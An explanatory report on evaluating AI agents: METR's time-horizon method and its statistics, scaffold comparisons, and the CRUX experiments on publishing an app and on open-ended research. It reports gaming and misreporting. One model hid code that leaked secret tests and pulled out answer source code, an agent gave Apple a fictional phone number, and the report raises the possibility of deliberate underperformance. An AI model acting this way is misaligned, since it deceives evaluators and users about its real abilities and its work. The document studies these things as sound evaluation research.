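p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, which keeps large families from dominating.

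Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. With only two task lengths, the curve can match both rates exactly. At one hour, (1/h)^β must be 1/4, and at 16 hours, (16/h)^β must be 4. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 16^β = 16, so β = 1 and h = 4 hours. The 80% horizon is 4 × 1/4, or one hour, which matches the agent's 80% pass rate on one-hour tasks.

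If the agent had made only ten attempts at 16-hour tasks and passed three of them instead of two, β would fall to 0.81 and the horizon would rise by 40%, to 5.6 hours.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, and more tries would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

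### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Most of METR's measurements use ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. Many programmers expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better than these, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into them.

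In February 2026, a researcher at METR compared two models' time horizons under different scaffolds. The comparison used bootstrap samples, which are artificial data sets made by redrawing the real results at random with replacement. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5% of them, which favors Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

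The researcher looked for spurious failures by reading runs where the commercial scaffolds did much worse. In some, the grader had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher rescored them. Other failures came from how the agents worked. GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. On a task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code used up most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results.

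Token budgets were another possible explanation. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, with every scaffold. Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code was still rising near the limit, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. AISI found larger gains from bigger budgets on cyber tasks, but METR's result covers only one model with one scaffold, on mostly different tasks.

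The scaffold result seems to conflict with CORE-Bench, where Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score. The two evaluations used different tasks and compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. METR chooses scaffolds to suit the model, and in its preliminary figures, Opus 4.5 appears to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. CORE-Agent, the scaffold Claude Code beat on CORE-Bench, had instructions written for much weaker models.

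METR's researcher adds that Claude Code and Codex are built for work in which a person checks in often, while METR's agents work alone. This may partly explain the tie, but it can't explain the contrast with CORE-Bench, where the agents also worked alone.

The test was also too imprecise to rule out moderate gains. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 release of the current suite, gives a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5's time horizon, so a scaffold that lengthened the horizon by a third could easily have gone unnoticed. Even a routine change of software can favor some models over others. The same release reports that, on the older tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with METR's own testing software, Vivaria, than with its replacement, AISI's Inspect, while three Claude models showed no significant difference.

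### How the chart came to rank models

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. When a new model gets the longest horizon so far, people report it like a sports record. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole tech world seems to be waiting for the next update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost screenshots of the chart, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Reference sites such as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* list the horizons model by model, like a leaderboard.

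METR mainly wanted to measure the rate of progress. One of the method's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the most important results were the slope of the long-run trend and its extrapolation, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model".

An error that has little effect on the trend in time horizons can still change how models rank. A doubling time of 196 days gives about 11 doublings over the six years from 2019 to 2025. If the newest model's horizon were wrong by a factor of two, that count would be off by one doubling, or about 9%, but the same error could move the model several places in the ranking.

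The January update shows how far individual horizons can move. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days (the figures for models before 2023 were carried over), but the horizons of individual models changed a good deal:

| Model | Original suite, minutes (95% interval) | Suite 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
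| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |

The order of these five models stayed the same, but the ratio between the top two horizons fell. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The shorter-term trend also changed, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 to 131 days.

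### Why close models are hard to order

Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and all models share those tasks. If the suite is too easy, for example, every model's measured horizon is too long.

The chance that the model with the longer estimated horizon is really ahead depends on the size of its lead and on how correlated the errors in the two estimates are. If we treat the logarithms of the horizons as normally distributed, the published intervals for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the new figures imply standard errors of about 0.37 and 0.36 on the natural-log scale, where Opus 4.5 leads by 0.40. If the errors were independent, Opus 4.5 would have a 78% chance of really being ahead. If they had a correlation of 0.8, which is an invented figure, the chance would be 96%. With the same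 correlation, a model that led by only 10% would have about a 66% chance of really being ahead. METR says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The intervals also don't account for differences in elicitation. Opus 4.5 ran on ReAct with 8 million tokens, and GPT-5 ran on Triframe with twice as many. The comparison is fair only if METR came equally close to each model's best possible performance.

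METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. It has limited staff and prioritizes tests that inform judgments about risk. When Metavert read METR's data on October 6, 2026, the last logged update was from May 8. The model at the top of the chart was therefore the best of those METR had published results for, but may not have been the best available.

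The order can also depend on the success rate chosen. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, against 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80%, Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 32 minutes. By the formula above, both models have a predicted success rate of about 74% on tasks of about 50 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is ahead on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones.

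That reversal may come partly from the curve-fitting, because METR estimates the slope, β, separately for each model. If all models share one β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the order is the same at every success rate. METR found, as did Nguyen and Fithian, that a shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes. The separate slopes seem to reflect a lot of noise.

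### What the choice of curve can do

In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made its curves too flat. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested other defensible choices in its statistical note, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours.

An agent near the limit of the task suite can get a longer horizon by failing easy tasks. When one test counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. The flatter curve falls more slowly on long tasks, where there is little data to correct it, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

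Another test removed the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had improved sharply over Opus 4.5. On one task, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Those five tasks are public, so Opus 4.6 could have memorized the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimization tasks.

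The human times are uncertain too. The note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the suite's longest tasks probably rank as longest because their times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might shorten those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Most of these alternatives stay inside METR's published intervals, as much because the intervals are wide as because the method is stable.

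ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how similar doubts about human times would affect the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

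Equal ratios of human time may also represent unequal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects the size of the gaps between models more than the order of the models.

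### Cheating that changes the horizon

Reward hacking can affect a horizon more than any of these statistical choices. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating.

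For example, suppose the invented agent now passes 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but it cheats on half of those passes. Its results on one-hour tasks are unchanged.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 20% | 4.0 hours |
| Leave out | 25% | 4.7 hours |
| Count as successes | 40% | 8.5 hours |

When an agent cheats on a task, that run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with an ability it didn't show, but a failing score may understate what it can do. When the goal is to estimate the most the agent can do, the best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

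The evaluator's rule affects some models' ranks more than others, because models cheat at different rates. The agent above would rank below an honest agent with a six-hour horizon under two of the three rules and above it under the third. METR also believes the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so using the same scaffold for every model wouldn't remove the problem.

### The critics' case and METR's reply

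In April 2026, critics argued that METR's intervals were too wide to separate models that any programmer could tell apart, and blamed a shortage of long tasks. They pointed out that 82 of the 228 tasks take a person less than four minutes. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its attempts at these. The information an attempt gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, so each of these attempts gives about 8% as much as an attempt at a task the model passes half the time. The total of 228 tasks therefore overstates the evidence about a strong model.

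The critics also complained that METR had ignored Claude Code and Codex, but withdrew the complaint after learning of the February test. A METR researcher replied that the differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals, because most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, which the models share. This is a fair answer for models far apart on the chart, but a weak one for models separated by 10% or 20%.

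METR staff agreed that the suite needed more long tasks, but said money alone wouldn't be enough to produce them. Collecting the existing human completion times had taken several researcher-years, and few tasks that take a person more than 16 hours are fully self-contained. MirrorCode, a set of long tasks that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, was less representative than the existing suite, and models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

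In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to what people infer about real work from the horizons. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR had already given reasons to expect a large gap. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers lack background knowledge, like new hires. An employee who knows the project would be faster, so the same work would count as a shorter task. METR also reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but we can't use it to judge whether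 the chart puts the models in the right order.

### Running out of long tasks

The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and no task was longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated.

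METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the number literally. In January she had predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought this much too conservative. The result was good evidence that models were improving faster than she had expected, but poor evidence of how far Opus 4.6 was ahead of its rivals.

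On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Like AISI's estimate of 14 hours, a horizon in this range depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve, so two models could differ greatly in ability and get similar horizons.

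A month later, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 without trying to calculate a time horizon. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) reported that it could not set an upper bound with those tasks. It had to rely partly on other evidence to judge what the model could not do.

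*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's next large update, which has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. METR could not have supported the work-week figure without the new tasks, because every task in the old suite was shorter than that.

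For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

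Ten days later, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that compares models directly. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than two dots on the chart, and the pilot needs no estimate of how long the task would take an unaided person. But the speed-up was measured on only one script, and a model that helps less with this kind of optimization could still help more with other research.

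## Publishing an iPhone app: one realistic task, run once

METR needs many tasks to fit its curve, and long tasks are slow and expensive to produce. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents can do one job only needs to test that job. In early 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent write an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. This was the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. They planned to run a new experiment every one or two months, and AI research was one of the later subjects.

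### Five loose criteria

CRUX runs open-world evaluations, which are long, realistic trials that evaluators judge mainly by reading what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues give five criteria for recognizing one. The table applies them to the app and to Anthropic's $20,000 C compiler experiment.

| Criterion | iPhone app | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Involves real users, services or platforms | Yes, Apple's store | No, the agents had no internet access |
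| Would take a person days or weeks | Several days, mostly in review | Yes |
| Consists of one task or a few | Yes | Yes |
| Lets people help with incidental obstacles | Yes | Yes |
| Relies on close reading instead of an average score | Yes | Yes |

No single criterion decides whether an evaluation is open-world, so the compiler experiment qualifies even though it ran in a sealed-off environment. The classification can also depend on who grades the work. GDPval, OpenAI's set of long professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade it and an ordinary benchmark when a language model does.

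Kapoor and colleagues argue that measuring average performance is different from measuring best-case performance. CRUX looks for the best case because something agents can do today only with a large budget and a helpful engineer may soon be widespread, and the people it affects need time to prepare. An average can hide such a capability. If agents published an app in one try out of ten, their benchmark score would be 10%, but Apple could already have a spam problem because a spammer can try ten times.

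### How the experiment worked

Many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code, so Kapoor and colleagues asked for only a simple app and focused on the bureaucratic side of releasing it. The agent had to sign the app with the right certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill out Apple's forms and deal with Apple's reviewers. If agents can do all this alone, spammers could send the store thousands of apps.

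Choosing one task for its practical importance makes sense for an early warning, but one task is a very weak basis for ranking models, because a model may happen to suit it. In the earlier worked example of rank reliability, where the model and interaction variances were all 1, a single attempt at a single task gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 1 + 1 + 3.29), or 0.16.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can control a browser and keep working for days. It had nearly full control of a virtual Mac, along with GitHub, Gmail and Apple developer accounts. Kapoor and colleagues chose OpenClaw because it suited the task, despite its known security risks. They kept most of its default settings and so did fairly little to draw out the agent's best performance, which means a failure would have been weak evidence that agents can't publish apps. Ranking models would also require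 testing them in other scaffolds, since OpenClaw may suit Opus 4.6 better than it suits competing models.

The team did two dry runs, stopping each before the submission to Apple, and fixed the bugs they found in the scaffold. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The fixes kept spurious failures out of the main run, but the team made them after watching only one model, much as CORE-Agent's designers wrote its hints after watching GPT-4o. A fair comparison would give every model its own dry runs and the same amount of repair work.

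The team also told the agent that it was being evaluated. Models increasingly recognize tests and sometimes behave differently in them, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that they could hide the test from the agent, especially as CRUX publishes its plans. They also argued that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. This is right about successes, but a failure would be harder to interpret, since a model that knows about a test could underperform on purpose.

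Because the team was open about the test, it could explain the rules to the agent. The team would judge the agent on avoidable requests for help, but the agent could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Kapoor and colleagues feared that without this explanation, the agent would avoid asking for help even when it should. Models may react differently to such instructions, which also makes them harder to rank.

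### What the agent did

In 45 minutes, the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The app works, although its sound switch does nothing and the picture in its store listing has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

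People stepped in five times. Four of these were unrelated to the agent's ability. For example, Apple blocks simulated mouse clicks on sensitive windows, such as the one for approving a login, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The fifth was avoidable. The agent could not find the login details the team had given it earlier, so it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored access key that let it continue without logging in.

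Letting people clear incidental obstacles is appropriate when the goal is to find the most an agent can do, because a blocked mouse click doesn't show whether the agent can prepare an app. But someone has to decide which obstacles are incidental, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgment call. If two agents being compared each needed help once or twice, one such call could decide which ranked higher.

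The agent's other error needed no intervention, and the team noticed it only when reviewing the logs. On Apple's form, the agent entered a phone number reserved for fictional use instead of asking for a real one. The team suspects that its instructions encouraged this by counting requests for help against the agent. Ranking agents by the number of interventions is therefore risky, since an agent that invents a phone number scores better than one that asks for a real one.

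Writing and submitting the app cost $25. The total came to about $1,000 because the scaffold woke the agent every five minutes to check for Apple's reply, instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30. Partway through the wait, and without being asked, the agent started delegating these checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400. If the agent ran without a break, the $975 spent on waiting implies that it switched to the cheaper method after about eight hours.

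A generous budget kept the run from ending while the agent was waiting. But the final cost is a poor estimate of the agent's usual cost, because in another run the agent might find the saving much later or never.

Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple's product security team four weeks before they published the result. One success was enough reason to do so, because a spammer would have to do the setup only once, and it didn't matter to Apple whether another model would have done better.

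### Why one run cannot rank agents

Suppose agent P publishes an app in 90% of its runs and agent Q in 60%. If each runs once, P succeeds and Q fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Q succeeds and P fails with probability 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The other 58% of the time, they tie. More runs help, but slowly:

| Runs per agent | P ahead | Tie | Q ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| 5 | 79% | 16% | 6% |
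| 10 | 92% | 6% | 3% |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 101%.)

Running each of two models ten times at $1,000 a run would cost $20,000 and put 20 test apps into Apple's review queue. The team had stopped its dry runs early to avoid burdening that queue. Two leading models would probably differ by less than 30 points, so it would take many more runs to separate them.

One run per agent can be enough when the gap between them is very large. If one agent succeeds 99% of the time and another 1%, a single run each puts the better one ahead 98% of the time. The gaps came close to this in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, where successive Claude models attempted the compiler project. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't handle any large real program, and Opus 4.6's compiled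 Linux. Differences this large are unlikely to be luck, though improvements in Carlini's scaffold may account for some of them.

### The compiler and browser disputes

Carlini had 16 copies of Opus 4.6 work on the C compiler for two weeks. They wrote 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites. Some readers thought the agents had done months of expert work in days. Others pointed out that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, without extra setup.

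Kapoor and colleagues say the dispute arose because it was unclear what the experiment was meant to show. The experiment was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for everyday use.

This is slightly unfair to Carlini, who did name a target. He called the project a "capability benchmark" for what models can "just barely achieve", and he listed the compiler's defects himself. It relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and it produces slower code with all its optimizations on than GCC does with all of them off. But he had also begun with a list of requirements for a finished product, including that the compiler be written from scratch, optimize code, be compatible with GCC and be able to compile Linux. Readers could judge the compiler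 against those requirements or as a test of the models' limits.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) treats the two questions separately. Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, considers the project a milestone because the agents kept a large system coherent. He compares the result to the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he doubts that the compiler will work well on programs unlike those in the tests. The 99% score is therefore a better measure of how well agents satisfy a test suite than of how well they build compilers.

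The dispute over a web browser was sharper. In January 2026, the coding company Cursor reported that hundreds of agents had worked for about a week and written over a million lines of code for a browser. Its chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Two days after Cursor's report, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) accepted that nobody expected a rival to Chrome, but wanted a browser that at least compiles and displays a simple page.

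Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, gave his side a week later in an interview with the programmer Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Lin said he had never meant the browser for real use. He wanted to see how a scaffold for many agents behaves at large scale, and about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. He deliberately let the agents save code with small errors, because making every version compile would have slowed them all down. He also showed the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and without JavaScript.

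A version that doesn't compile may be an acceptable result of working fast if Lin was studying coordination, but it is a failure if he was testing whether agents can build a browser. Cursor described the aim in its report as finding out how far agents could be pushed on projects that take human teams months, which fits either purpose.

Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a basic browser in three days with a single agent, using 20,000 lines of code. This is good evidence that making a simple browser doesn't require thousands of agents, but it doesn't settle Lin's question of whether thousands of agents can work together.

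Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which ability they are measuring and what would follow from a success. Their own criterion was whether the app appeared in the store. That criterion is clear, and Apple decided whether the app met it, but it sets a low bar for quality, as the broken sound switch shows.

### Objections and replies

Kapoor and colleagues concede that an open-world evaluation, as a sample of one, can't support averages or rankings, but they argue that one success is enough to show that something is possible. One success is still weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, since an agent that publishes an app in only 5% of its runs could succeed on its first.

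Repeating the run would help, but according to *Transect* (2026), a paper on monitoring long evaluations, long runs cost too much to repeat often, which leaves final scores vulnerable to chance and isolated anecdotes. A final score also hides abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to cheat. Reading the logs can help reveal these and show whether a success came from steady work or one lucky guess, but it can't make up for having few runs.

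Human help makes it harder to tell what an agent did itself, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators record when, why and how people stepped in. Such a record can miss the most important help. Their survey of open-world evaluations describes the human role in the compiler project as monitoring, and Carlini didn't write the compiler's code. But when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he built a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler, so that each agent could work on a different bug. Carlini says that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. A fair description of the result is that Opus 4.6 can write a C compiler when an expert designs the tests and improves them along the way.

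Another objection is that websites change. Apple may revise its forms, and a future agent could find the published logs of this experiment online and follow them. An evaluator can avoid this by using a sealed copy of the web, but that makes the task less realistic, because a person publishing an app would look things up too. That realism is a good reason to use the live web when testing whether agents can publish apps today, but Kapoor and colleagues accept that results from a repeat a year later would not be comparable.

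No one can reproduce the run exactly, either. Kapoor and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off, because the standardization that makes benchmarks repeatable also makes them less like real work. They released the full logs so outsiders can check their account. Logs from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and any review may miss something. Because the team found the invented phone number so late, it now recommends having a second agent watch the first and flag problems during the run.

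### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Several members of the CRUX team also worked on a study of how dependable agents are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate four aspects of this:

- consistency, meaning similar results when the agent repeats a task
- robustness to rephrased instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools
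- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows.

One of their measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. The table compares this score with two other measures for agents P and Q and a weak agent, Z.

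| Agent | Success rate | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% | 0.64 |
| Q | 60% | 99% | 8% | 0.04 |
| Z | 10% | 41% | under 0.1% | 0.64 |

P and Q are almost equally capable of publishing an app at all, but P is about seven times as likely to do it five times in a row. Z is as consistent as P because it almost always fails. A buyer who looked only at consistency could choose Z, so consistency is useful only alongside the success rate.

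Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 TAU-bench tasks with no known errors. Each model attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and almost none on GAIA. Many models could solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can approach a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

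Progress was uneven across the four aspects. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their own chances of success more accurately. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many still did worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

These results come from one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold might make the same models more or less dependable. Five runs per task also overstate the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should have a consistency of 0, but in five runs it can't split its results evenly, and its expected score is 0.2. Neither benchmark contains anything like a ten-day job, so the study can't show how often Opus 4.6 would get an app published.

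How dependable an agent needs to be depends on who uses it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. A spammer could tolerate a much lower success rate. At $25 per submission, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would cost about $250 per published app, if the spammer checks for replies cheaply and Apple doesn't close the account.

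A company that lets an agent publish updates unsupervised needs it to succeed many times in a row. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which Kundu (2026) describes in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, tests whether an agent can complete its work twenty times in a row. It grades the records the agent leaves behind instead of its messages. An agent with a 90% success rate would manage twenty in a row 12% of the time, and it would need a rate of about 97% to have an even chance. Even the successful CRUX run would have been a problem for such a company, because the agent gave Apple a false phone number.

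## Giving agents an open research question: what a failure shows

CRUX's iPhone experiment succeeded, and one success was enough to show that an agent can publish an app. The project's second experiment, on AI research, failed, and a failure is harder to interpret. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. The study came out in July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

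Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that agents will soon do AI research themselves. By mid-2026, agents had already beaten human experts at some research tasks where the goal was to improve a single number, such as the time it takes to train a small language model. But much research has no such number, and someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, and notice when an approach has failed.

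### How a shadow evaluation works

Some developers have tested agents on open-ended research by submitting the agents' papers to conferences for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues see two problems with this. Reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, much as developers on Chatbot Arena could test many variants and publish one score.

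In a shadow evaluation, the agent works on the same question as a team of researchers whose paper is not yet public. The agent can't have memorized their answer in training and can't find it online, so it can have full web access. The researchers write the question without hinting at promising approaches, help set the budget, and grade the agent's paper on a conference review form. Because they have spent months on the question, they can spot weaknesses that a hurried reviewer would miss.

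This protection lasts only until the researchers publish, so evaluators need a steady supply of new questions. It also limits outside checks. One of the two papers was still private in August, so the team withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for that question.

The "Personas" question, from researchers at AISI and elsewhere, was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The "TabPFN" question came from a group that included researchers at the University of Toronto. TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, and its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect harmful drops, ignore harmless changes in the data, and exploit something special about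 this kind of network.

### What the agents did in six days

The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the iPhone experiment. Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for renting graphics processors, and a 120-hour deadline, which the team later extended by 24 hours. One subagent acted as a conference referee and saw only the finished PDF. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

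The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. People stepped in to work around a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. Before the runs, nine of the 11 coauthors had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic.

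The research was much weaker. On a scale where 4 is a borderline accept and 6 is a strong accept, Personas scored 2 and TabPFN scored 1.

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". He agreed from his own experience that those signals don't work, but a few failed attempts can't rule out all the others. The paper also proposed an alarm that uses only the network's predictions. Nguyen considered it a copy of earlier methods, and it scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

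David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found its choice of traits and data hard to justify and its prose so hedged that it obscured the findings. He did find one result significant. Training a model on the style of misaligned answers did not make it give misaligned answers more broadly, though earlier work had led him to expect it would.

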